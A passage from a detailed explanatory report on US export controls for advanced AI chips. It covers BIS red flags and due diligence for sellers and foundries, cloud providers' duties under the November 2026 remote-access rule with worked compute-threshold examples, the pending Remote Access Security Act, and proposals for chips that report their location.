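- The company has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the other versions.
- The seller cannot find out where somebody will install the chips or where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The shipping papers name a recipient with no obvious use for large numbers of AI chips, such as a mail center or a freight forwarder.
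- The customer shares an address, or nearly shares one, with a company on a US restricted-party list.
- The address given for the end user belongs to a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The buyer's address is in a country for which the chips need a license.
- The data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- A customer that rents out computing power does not or cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

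The first item applies to American customers as well as foreign ones, and every company founded after October 2022 meets it, including a good part of the AI industry. Because most new customers raise this red flag, it gives the seller almost no information about any of them, but it still triggers the duty to ask. In practice, a seller of AI chips should question nearly every new customer, so BIS has come close to creating a general know-your-customer duty without writing one into the regulations.

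The item about power and cooling is much more informative because it concerns physical infrastructure, such as a substation, which is harder for a front company to fake than a business history.

BIS also suggested checks on new customers, especially those outside the close allies in Country Group A:1. The seller should look up when the customer was incorporated and who owns it, tell the customer that the chips fall under US rules, and get a signed certification that names the end user and the end use. The seller should also have the data center confirm in writing that it can run the servers and that the end user may operate there. BIS calls it a best practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Data centers that can supply 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny because they could train large models for Chinese companies. Assuming two kilowatts for each Nvidia Blackwell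 chip, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 10 megawatts would run about 5,000 chips.

These are recommendations, and BIS told companies that already have their own certificates to keep whatever works best. Ignoring the recommendations does not in itself break a rule, but a seller that does so would struggle to explain later why it missed a warning sign on BIS's published list.

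### When BIS presumes the worst

So far BIS has to show what a seller knew. A presumption moves that work to the seller.

In another document of May 13, 2025, BIS told the industry that certain AI chips designed by Chinese companies, such as Huawei's Ascend, had likely been designed or produced in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring BIS's own knowledge on industry. Hughes Hubbard, another law firm, calls it the first warning of its kind to presume a "high probability". After such a notice, a company that buys or finances an Ascend chip can hardly claim it was unaware of the problem, and General Prohibition Ten bars buying or financing an item with knowledge of a violation.

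The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with foundries. Unlike a server maker, a foundry may be unsure about what it is making as well as about the buyer. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of orders from companies from China and other D:5 countries for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. By January 2025 it had concluded that this was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limits, and a customer could order silicon just under the limit and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. Designers could also lie, and contracts could forbid the foundry to examine the design files, which in any case do not readily show how fast a chip will be.

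BIS's January 2025 rule relies on features that a foundry can check for itself. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, the rule presumes that a logic chip is a restricted data-center chip if the foundry makes it on a "16/14 nanometer" or finer process, or with transistors that are not flat. Without a license, the foundry or packager can ship the chip only if it overcomes the presumption. The presumption covers an enormous number of harmless chips, including those in ordinary phones, so the rule is workable only because there are ways to overcome it.

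WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways for a foundry to show that a chip is below the export-control limits. A designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorized", can attest that the chip is below the performance limit. The foundry can package the chip itself in a permitted location and confirm that it is within the transistor limit, which is 30 billion in the basic case. Or a packaging company on BIS's approved list can package the chip and confirm the transistor count. That list, *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, includes Amkor, Intel and Samsung.

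A foundry that honestly believed a false data sheet had a good defense with BIS under a knowledge standard, but its belief is irrelevant under the presumption. The foundry must have a license or one of the three kinds of proof, two of which use a transistor count that does not depend on the designer's word.

In November 2026 BIS barred many designers from using those two counting routes. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade daily ETNews, describes the change. Designers now need approved or authorized status if they, or their ultimate parents, are in a D:5 country, in Country Groups D:1 or D:4 (two overlapping lists of countries of concern), or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts, each under the limit, and ordering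 the parts from foundries in Taiwan or South Korea.

The rule burdens designers who don't make AI chips. Suppose a Malaysian company designs a chip with five billion transistors for security cameras. In October 2026 its foundry could package the chip, count the transistors and ship it, but in December the count no longer helps. Although nobody could mistake the chip for an AI processor, the company must persuade BIS that it is trustworthy, which depends on its owners rather than its product. According to 이, small designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes that relied on transistor counts. Six of the 24 packagers on the approved list are Korean.

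BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for chip designers to apply for authorized status from April 13 to December 31, 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. Companies that apply in time may count as authorized for a further 180 days.

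### Licenses and their conditions

When a sale needs a license, BIS decides whether the buyer is acceptable and can require the seller to keep checking the buyer as a condition of the license. A seller that breaks a license condition commits a violation even if the chips are where they should be and are used harmlessly. In an ordinary sale, a seller that ignores a red flag is liable only if the sale turns out to be forbidden.

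The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China requires independent testing, security procedures, customer screening, certifications and proof that the shipments will not harm supply to American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. It also limits remote use by anyone who is in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is, and by users who fall under certain other export restrictions. The seller therefore has to answer for people who may never sign a contract with it and whom only its customer can identify.

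A chip seller can read a Chinese buyer's screening procedures and require them by contract, but it cannot easily see whether the buyer follows them. The buyer also has a strong commercial reason to rent out idle chips. A license condition is therefore better at settling who is responsible for a failure than at preventing one.

Under the five-country license requirement of November 2026, sellers who previously had to decide for themselves whether a Malaysian operator was genuine now collect much the same facts and send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides. BIS chose the five countries because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Commerce also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse status under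 the export rules.

Morrison Foerster explains that the exemption for American-owned buyers applies if either the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the goods) or the end user qualifies. Sellers report monthly, and the first cycle began on December 1, 2026, according to Gayed. The exemption makes the identity of the buyer's parent company the most important question on the form, because a smuggler in Kuala Lumpur who can pass for a Texas company's subsidiary avoids BIS's review. The seller's own check is then the only one before shipment.

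### An order for 2,000 chips

In December 2026 a server maker in California receives an order from a reseller in Manila that it has never dealt with. The reseller wants quick delivery of 250 servers with eight B200 chips each, 2,000 chips in all. It has enclosed a certificate stating that the chips are for "regional cloud services" and a letter from a data center outside Manila that has 1.5 megawatts of power available. A trading company in Hong Kong will pay the deposit.

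The Philippines is not one of the five countries, and an ordinary sale there needs no license. Whether this sale is lawful depends on who is behind it and where the servers will end up.

The server maker has several red flags in hand before it asks anything. The reseller registered in February 2026, so it bought no chips before October 2022. It is not going to use the servers itself, and it has not named anyone who will. The payment comes from a company with no visible role in the deal. Then there is the power. At two kilowatts a chip, the order needs

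2,000 × 2 kW = 4,000 kW, or 4 megawatts

The data center can run only 750 of the 2,000 chips. The quantity also matters for the new remote-access control, § 744.24, which applies above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Each chip has a TPP of 36,000, so a Chinese company would exceed that threshold by renting 334 of them.

The server maker now has a duty to inquire. These are the questions it needs to put, with answers of both kinds:

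| Question | Answer that does not suffice | Answer that the seller can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use the chips? | "Cloud customers in the region" | The operator's name and address, its main tenants, and where each one's ultimate parent has its headquarters |
| Who owns the reseller? | A copy of its business license | Ownership records up to the ultimate parent, matched against a public register |
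| Where will the other 1,250 chips run? | "The data center is expanding" | A power contract with the local utility, or the address of another site |
| Why is a Hong Kong company paying? | "It is our partner" | A financing agreement that explains its role, and the names of its owners |
| Will a company from China or another D:5 country train models on the chips? | A signed "no" from the reseller | A signed statement from the operator, which knows its tenants, with a right to audit |
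| Who will install the servers? | "Our own engineers" | The server maker's technicians, who record the serial numbers on site |

The answers in the middle column may be true. BIS suggests asking a new customer for its business license, but both an honest startup and a front company would have one. The reseller's signed "no" is worthless because the reseller does not know the tenants.

Suppose the reseller replies with a second letter in which the data center's director promises 4 megawatts by spring. The server maker has learned nothing, since the same person wrote both letters, and the red flag is still unexplained under BIS's fifth step. If the server maker ships and the servers go to China, the correspondence will show that it saw the problem and accepted an answer that did not solve it.

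The reply could also be better. The utility might confirm a new connection for April. The operator might be a subsidiary of a Philippine telephone company, which confirms the order when the server maker calls a number it found itself. The Hong Kong firm might be a known equipment lender whose owners appear on no list. The server maker could then ship 750 chips now and the rest when the power is on. BIS's guidance would allow the sale because every red flag would have an explanation that does not depend on the reseller's word.

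If the reseller refuses to answer, presses for delivery or suddenly halves the order without saying why, the server maker should stop the sale. It can apply to BIS for a license or decline the order. Most companies would decline, and the six steps don't require them to tell BIS why. The reseller can then take the same order to another vendor with a more convincing letter about the power supply.

If the data center is in Malaysia instead, the server maker needs a license regardless of the answers it gets, unless the operator has an American parent. The reseller might say the operator has one and send a Delaware certificate of incorporation. That certificate proves that a Delaware company exists, but not where it is headquartered or who owns it. If the owner is in Shenzhen, the sale is unlicensed and the server maker is liable, even if the certificate looked convincing.

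### Do certificates prove anything?

Certificates are weak evidence because anyone can sign one, and the buyers a seller most needs to catch have the most reason to lie. The criminal cases that Morrison Foerster describes strongly support this concern. In a November 2025 indictment, prosecutors alleged that four people had used a Florida front company, Janford Realtor, to buy AI chips for China, with fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. In the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, prosecutors described a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Its members allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, relabeled them with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters".

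In these schemes the front company was in the United States, so selling to it was a domestic sale, which needs no export license, and the company would have signed any assurance the vendor requested. This is presumably why BIS tells sellers to question domestic customers too.

But the same cases also had warning signs outside the certificates. Janford Realtor was, judging by its name, a property business. Prosecutors charged the operators of ALX Solutions, a California company, in August 2025. The company was incorporated 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips it allegedly shipped. It named freight forwarders as the final recipients, and its money came from companies in China and Hong Kong that did not appear on the shipping papers. It also failed a check that BIS made in Singapore. A seller that compared such a customer's certificate with the incorporation date and the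 bank transfer, rather than merely filing it, would have had good reason to stop.

A customer's statements are more useful when the seller can check them against something outside the customer's control. An address, a power contract and a parent company's name can all be checked this way, whereas a customer can easily write "We will comply with the EAR" without meaning it. BIS recognizes the value of checking in its advice about site visits and independent auditors. A site visit shows where the servers are on only one day, but chips that report their own location could extend the check over time.

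A buyer's signed certificate also has a legal use, even if it is false. The EAR prohibits misrepresentation in export documents, so a buyer who signs a false certificate commits a further offense and leaves evidence of intent. This helps American prosecutors punish buyers they can reach, but it does little about a reseller in Manila that dissolves itself after the delivery.

A chip seller may rely on its customer's statements when there are no red flags, so a seller that wants the sale has a reason to collect certificates without reading them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks exporters to check the documents they receive for errors, omissions and mismatched details, and warns that a customer's refusal to sign may itself be a red flag. Whether sellers take this seriously depends on whether BIS pursues companies that had warning signs in their files.

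Court records can't be used to measure how much diversion sellers' questions to buyers prevent, because they cover only smugglers who got past the questions. A reseller that gave up when a server maker asked for its electricity contract would not appear in any indictment.

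## What cloud providers must find out about their customers

A company that cannot satisfactorily answer a chip seller's questions can try to rent the chips instead. Until November 2026, US export law gave cloud providers very little reason to ask where such a customer came from.

### Why renting was not exporting

The EAR control goods, software and technology. When a company in Shenzhen rents a server in Norway, it sends its program and data over the internet, and the server runs the program and returns the results. Nothing that belongs to the provider goes to Shenzhen. BIS therefore concluded in its January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. If the results were sensitive, BIS considered the customer, not the provider, to be their exporter.

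BIS reasoned the same way about software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS held in several opinions that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting the program, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014.

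The reasoning works well for most goods, because someone who rents a machine tool needs to have it in the workshop. Compute is different because the customer needs only the output, which can be sent over a network. A Chinese-owned company that could not buy one B200 without a license could rent 2,000 of them in a Norwegian data center without anyone needing a license, unless the provider knew that the work was for something like missiles or military intelligence.

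A cloud provider keeps some control over the compute it rents out, because it can cut off a tenant that turns out to be a military institute, whereas a server maker cannot take back a rack it has shipped to Shenzhen. But the provider can do this only if it knows who the tenant is, and the 2009 opinion gave it no reason to find out.

### The customer identification proposal of 2024

Before it controlled remote access, the US government tried to make cloud providers identify their customers. The effort began because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets and disappearing before investigators could trace them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules for American cloud providers, which US rules call providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI extended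 the concern to foreigners who rent American servers to train powerful models.

Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. An American provider would have had these duties:

- Run a written customer identification program. The provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it connects from, and do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, the people who in the end own or control it. It would then verify who they were.
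- Answer for its foreign resellers. The provider would make sure that each reseller ran a similar program, give Commerce the reseller's records on request, and drop resellers that did not comply.
- Certify to Commerce every year that the program was in place and up to date.
- Report to Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the total number of calculations in a training run.

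Commerce would also have gained the power to ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or whole countries.

The proposal covered only foreign customers, but it would have affected Americans too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. It would also have missed a good part of the market. A Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese customers would have had no duties, because it was neither an American provider nor a reseller of one.

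President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the duties to report training and to supervise resellers. The rest of the identification program came from the 2021 order, which Trump had signed himself and did not revoke. Commerce could have finished that part on its own, but it appears to have let the proposal lapse. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reported that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Such a bill would have little point if the 2024 reporting duty were in force.

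### What § 744.24 requires

Under § 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data center that will supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies or others from D:5 countries. BIS still does not treat renting out compute as an export, so the 2009 opinion formally stands, but in practice it now protects far fewer providers.

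The 2024 proposal would have applied to American cloud companies wherever their customers were, whereas § 744.24 can apply to chips under American export controls in any foreign data center, even one that no American company owns. But § 744.24 applies only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. It probably does not cover a Chinese company that rents B200s in Virginia, for example.

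The rule covers the advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the EAR's usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply, so a company cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

The license requirement applies only if the company shipping or transferring the chips has knowledge, as the EAR defines it, at the time of the transaction. If a server maker ships to a Norwegian operator without any sign that the main tenant is from Shenzhen, the shipment is lawful, and it stays lawful even if the server maker learns about the tenant a month later. The next shipment to the same operator would then need a license.

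For the rule to apply, the customer or its ultimate parent must be headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The nationality of its founders or engineers does not matter. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and compute supplied "to or for" the customer, so the customer cannot avoid the rule by putting a friendly company's name on the account or having someone else train the model on its behalf.

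The rule also covers later changes of use, which matters most to cloud providers. Suppose the Norwegian operator bought its chips for Norwegian banks and signs up a large Shenzhen tenant two years later. BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though nobody has moved or sold the chips, and the owner or operator needs a license for it. The license is required even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. The operator therefore has to check each large new tenant as a server maker checks a buyer.

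The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in its summary of the rule that data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry is wider than the license requirement. For example, a Singapore company with a Shanghai fund as a minority shareholder does not necessarily have a Chinese parent, so the fund may not affect whether a license is required, but the provider is still supposed to find out about it. BIS presents this as part of complying with a control that depends on knowledge, so a provider that checks nobody probably faces little risk if it never supplies a Chinese company, but its failure to check will look very bad if it does.

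Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people, are exempt because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The owner of a Chinese shopping app can therefore rent thousands of chips in Norway to rank its products. Because BIS bases the exemption on what the systems do, the owner presumably cannot also use those chips to train a language model. The provider can rely on the exemption with confidence only if it can tell the two uses apart.

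Providers that were already supplying significant compute to these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. An application still pending on that date would not be enough. BIS will decide applications case by case.

### How many chips the threshold allows

Compute is "significant" if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000. The older H200 runs at about 989 teraFLOPS at 16 bits:

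989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

Dividing the threshold by these figures gives the number of chips a provider can supply without a license:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 B200s

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 H200s

Both results are rounded down. Providers mostly rent out servers with eight chips each, so the limit comes to 41 B200 servers or 94 H200 servers.

This is quite a small installation. At two kilowatts a chip, 333 B200s draw about 0.7 megawatts, whereas the data centers that BIS told sellers to examine most closely in May 2025 could supply at least 10 megawatts. It is also far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 750,000 teraFLOPS, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the provisional threshold in Biden's order, would take

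10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷) = 1.33 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4.2 years

This assumes the chips always run at their theoretical maximum, which they never do. On the same assumption, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about five months, so a tenant just under the limit could still train a fairly capable model.

The threshold in Biden's order counted the calculations in a training run, however long it took, while the new rule uses TPP, which measures how fast the chips are. It therefore appears to cover a Shenzhen company that rents 400 B200s for a weekend but not one that rents 300 for three years, even though the second company does far more computing. A provider can easily apply the TPP test before it signs a contract, because it knows how many chips it will supply but not how long a customer's training run will last.

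It is less clear whose chips the provider has to add together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 B200s in the same building. Each has 7,200,000 TPP, and together they have 14,400,000. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". Morrison Foerster lists how the total is calculated among the key issues the industry should consider commenting on, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. In the meantime, a cautious provider will add the two companies' chips together.

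### A tenant at two sites

A subsidiary of a Shenzhen company wants 600 B200s from the Norwegian operator. The operator offers 300 near Oslo and 300 near Trondheim. Each site would supply 10,800,000 TPP, which is under the threshold, and the two together would supply 21,600,000.

The Norwegian operator needs a license if its two sites are "linked data centers", because BIS then adds up their compute, but not if they are separate installations with the same owner. Linked data centers are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies often run their sites this way so that a customer can move its work from one to another without noticing.

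This gives operators a reason to keep Chinese tenants on isolated machines, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to do so. Isolation makes it harder to train a large model across sites, because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which is harder between two cities than within one building. But it does very little to stop a tenant from using finished models, since 300 chips in Oslo and 300 in Trondheim can answer users' questions about as well as 600 in one place.

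The tenant could also rent 300 chips in Norway and 300 in South Korea from two operators that don't know of each other. Each would check its own total, correctly find that it was below the threshold, and sign. As BIS explains it, the rule counts what data centers supply, and no one is responsible for adding up what a customer has rented around the world. If the tenant connected the two sites with its own software, one could argue that they had become linked, but neither operator would have the knowledge that the license requirement depends on.

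A Chinese tenant that asks for exactly 333 B200s does not break the law by staying under a limit. The operator should still ask what the tenant needs them for and whether it rents elsewhere, because learning that the tenant has the other half in Seoul, for example, would give the operator knowledge. The EAR separately prohibit transactions intended to evade the rules, so an operator that deliberately helped split the order would face liability regardless of how the sites were connected.

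### A subsidiary with an unclear parent

A company registered in Singapore asks the Norwegian operator for 500 B200s, which total 18,000,000 TPP. Its only shareholder is a holding company in the Cayman Islands that does not publish its owners' names. The founders live in Singapore, and most of the engineers work in Hangzhou.

The operator has to work out where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The Singapore registration doesn't establish either. The engineers may work in an ordinary branch office, or the company may really be run from Hangzhou, with Singapore only a mailing address. The operator can ask for the Cayman company's shareholder register and find out where the directors live and who approves large contracts. If the register shows that a Hangzhou software company owns 80 percent of the shares, the tenant has a Chinese parent and the operator needs a license.

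Suppose instead that the company refuses to show the register, citing its investors' privacy. The BIS rule on companies with owners on the Entity List, now suspended, would require the seller to apply for a license. BIS's explanation of § 744.24 does not indicate a similar presumption. The license requirement there depends on knowledge, and an operator that honestly cannot find out who the owners are does not have actual knowledge. But a customer that wants 500 advanced chips and will not reveal its owners has raised a red flag. If the operator goes ahead without resolving it, BIS could argue that the operator was aware of a high probability that the facts that trigger the requirement were present.

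If the company were buying the 500 chips, the seller would be strictly liable for a mistake about its parent. An operator renting out the same chips is liable only if it knew about the parent, at least under § 744.24. The gap between selling and renting is therefore narrower than before November 2026, but a company with a well-hidden parent still finds it easier to rent than to buy.

A customer's ownership can also change after the contract begins. If the Hangzhou company buys a genuine Singapore startup halfway through a three-year rental, the data center is supplying a company with a Chinese parent from that day. A provider that checked ownership only at the start would not notice. To catch such changes, it could require tenants to report them and check the registers itself every few months. A provider that does neither may only be negligent, but one that learns of the takeover from a news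 report and keeps the chips running has knowledge.

### A reseller

The operator rents 1,000 B200s to a reseller in Dubai, which divides them among about fifty customers. Twelve of these customers have Chinese parent companies and rent 40 chips each, for a total of 480 chips, or 17,280,000 TPP.

The rule covers indirect access, so the reseller's customers count as well as the reseller, whose Dubai headquarters alone would not seem to make a license necessary. If a single Chinese customer had all 480 chips, the operator would clearly need a license once it knew. With twelve customers, the result depends on whether BIS adds them together.

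The reseller may reasonably refuse to name its customers, because the operator might approach them and offer a lower price. But the operator does not need the names. It could ask the reseller to report each month how many chips it has rented to customers with parent companies in D:5 countries or Macau, and pay an auditor to check a sample of the reports against the reseller's records. The contract could also bar the reseller from renting out more than 300 B200s in total to such customers.

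The 2024 proposal dealt with resellers much more directly. It would have made the American provider responsible for the reseller's identification program and let Commerce request the records. Under § 744.24, nobody has told the operator what it must collect, and the question after a violation will be what it knew. A careful operator can therefore design its own system, but it has no assurance that the system is good enough.

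A tenant that secretly resells its computing capacity is harder to catch. For example, a Norwegian weather company might rent 1,000 chips, use 200 and resell access to the other 800 to a customer in Shenzhen. Its paperwork would look sound because the company is real. The operator might notice only if it questioned why weather forecasting suddenly required so many chips.

### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

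Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments in which Chinese companies used chips remotely. If those rentals were lawful, providers only have to adapt to the new rule, but if not, the companies that supplied the chips, ran the data centers or lent the money could face penalties for what they did before November 2026.

There is a strong case that most of them were lawful. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such access. In January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) still reported BIS's position that cloud computing services are not exports. Politicians who wanted the new rule also assumed that the law had allowed such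 access. When the rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised it for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Courts are also reluctant to uphold penalties against a company that had no fair notice of what the law required, and BIS's published opinions had suggested that such access was legal.

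The case against them depends on the older requirement for a license to supply chips to companies headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security now describes that requirement as covering chips shipped "for" such companies, and calls the new control a "logical extension" of it. Read broadly, "for" could cover chips in a data center that an operator built to order for one Chinese tenant, where the tenant chose the chips and contracted to use every machine until the end of its useful life. The tenant then looks rather like the real end user, and the operator like a purchasing agent. This argument is reasonable for some deployments but much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider that had one Chinese customer among hundreds.

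BIS's treatment of existing services suggests that it was unsure how far its powers went. Providers that do not get a license within 90 days will "face future export restrictions", which is an odd threat if continuing the service is plainly a violation. The difficulty is probably that the chips are already in place and the tenant is the same after the deadline, so it is hard to identify an export or transfer that lacked a license. BIS can still deny the provider more chips, which may be worse for a cloud company than a fine.

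The dispute makes the 90-day deadline awkward for providers. To apply for a license, a provider has to tell BIS that it has been supplying a Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP. If BIS treats that past service as unlawful, the provider will in effect have admitted a violation, and its lenders and repair firms would also be exposed to liability under General Prohibition Ten.

Companies would normally ask BIS to clarify these points, but BIS did not draft the rule, so its licensing officers will have to interpret other people's wording. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow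 of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen this happen before.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to pass a law that closes the gap between buying and renting chips. In 2024 the House passed a bill to let the government regulate remote access to controlled technology, which it otherwise had no clear authority to do, according to Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate without a vote. Representative Mike Lawler introduced a new version in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

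The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would let Commerce control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act, as it already can exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Commerce could then require licenses for remote access and punish violations. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

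Unlike § 744.24, the bill would apply regardless of where the chips are, so Commerce could regulate the Chinese company that rents B200s in Virginia. Commerce would also not have to identify a transfer of chips, which would avoid the question of what an operator transfers when it signs a new tenant. The bill also lists no countries. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner described it as aimed at Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text refers only to "a foreign person", so a future administration could apply it to a French company. One of Baumgartner's examples of dangerous work was training systems that evade human oversight, which is a concern about the model as much as about the customer's country.

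The definition also covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The drafters presumably meant the provider's state of mind, since a customer could hardly rent a cluster of AI chips by negligence, but read literally, the words describe the foreign customer's. If Commerce applied them to the provider, it could penalize one that carelessly failed to find out who its customer was, and the long argument over whether carelessness can amount to knowledge would matter much less in civil cases. The bill does not change the standard for criminal liability.

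Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate. According to Caixin Global, the technology industry expects higher compliance costs and problems with customers' privacy, since providers would have to check identities more strictly and monitor use. Both concerns are reasonable, and the new data center rule already raises them to some extent.

In the Senate, the bill went to the Banking Committee, which was still considering it in June 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*). A companion bill introduced in December 2025 was waiting in the same committee (PolicySoup, *S. 3519 (119th) Congressional Activities*). Pressure for tighter chip controls has since grown in both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that in late November 2026 many Republican senators signaled that they would support a bill, possibly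 with enough votes to override a veto. But the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the Senate does not vote before then, the Remote Access Security Act will lapse, as its predecessor did, and its supporters will have to introduce it a third time.

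## What a vendor can observe about a customer's computing

Under § 744.24, a company needs a license only if it knows that its chips will supply a lot of compute to customers from China or another D:5 country. Several of the rules for chip sellers also depend on knowledge. The effect of these rules is therefore limited by what vendors can find out. A company that sells a rack soon can no longer observe it. A cloud provider keeps the machines in its own building and can measure almost everything about them, but it can't measure what the customer is computing.

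### After the sale

A server maker knows who bought a rack, what the buyer paid, where it was delivered and the serial number of each chip. These records don't show whether the buyer later resells the rack. The maker can use a serial number to trace a chip to its first buyer, but only after someone, such as a customs officer inspecting a shipment, reads the number off the chip.

A chip's maker learns more when the owner asks for support. A technician needs the serial number, the error logs and an address for the spare part, which together show roughly where the chip has gone. Owners who want to hide this can use independent repair firms, though. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China.

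A site visit lets someone see the chips. The visitor has to compare serial numbers with the invoice, because racks look much the same whatever is inside. The operator usually knows about the visit in advance. Some inspections have failed, as the next section describes.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip that reported its own location would fill some of these gaps. One method is to time a message. A server in Singapore sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in the hardware. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back after 4 milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

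4 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 400 km

A rack in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, can pass this test. A rack in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer, and a smuggler can delay the answer but cannot get it below that minimum. The test is much weaker at proving that a chip has moved, because a slow answer may only mean a congested line. Some secure data centers keep their chips off the internet, so a missing answer isn't proof of smuggling either.

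Nvidia has accepted location checks only as an option for its customers. In August 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned it over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip, the company publicly rejected backdoors and "kill switches" for disabling chips remotely, because it said hackers would exploit them. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software that data centers could choose to install, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages. The software would help an honest operator show where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

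The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself. These methods differ greatly in strength. An attestation is only a signed statement, with the same weaknesses as the certificates buyers already sign, so a law that accepted attestations would add little to what sellers collect now.

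The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account is plausible, since Nvidia had already announced software that does something similar.

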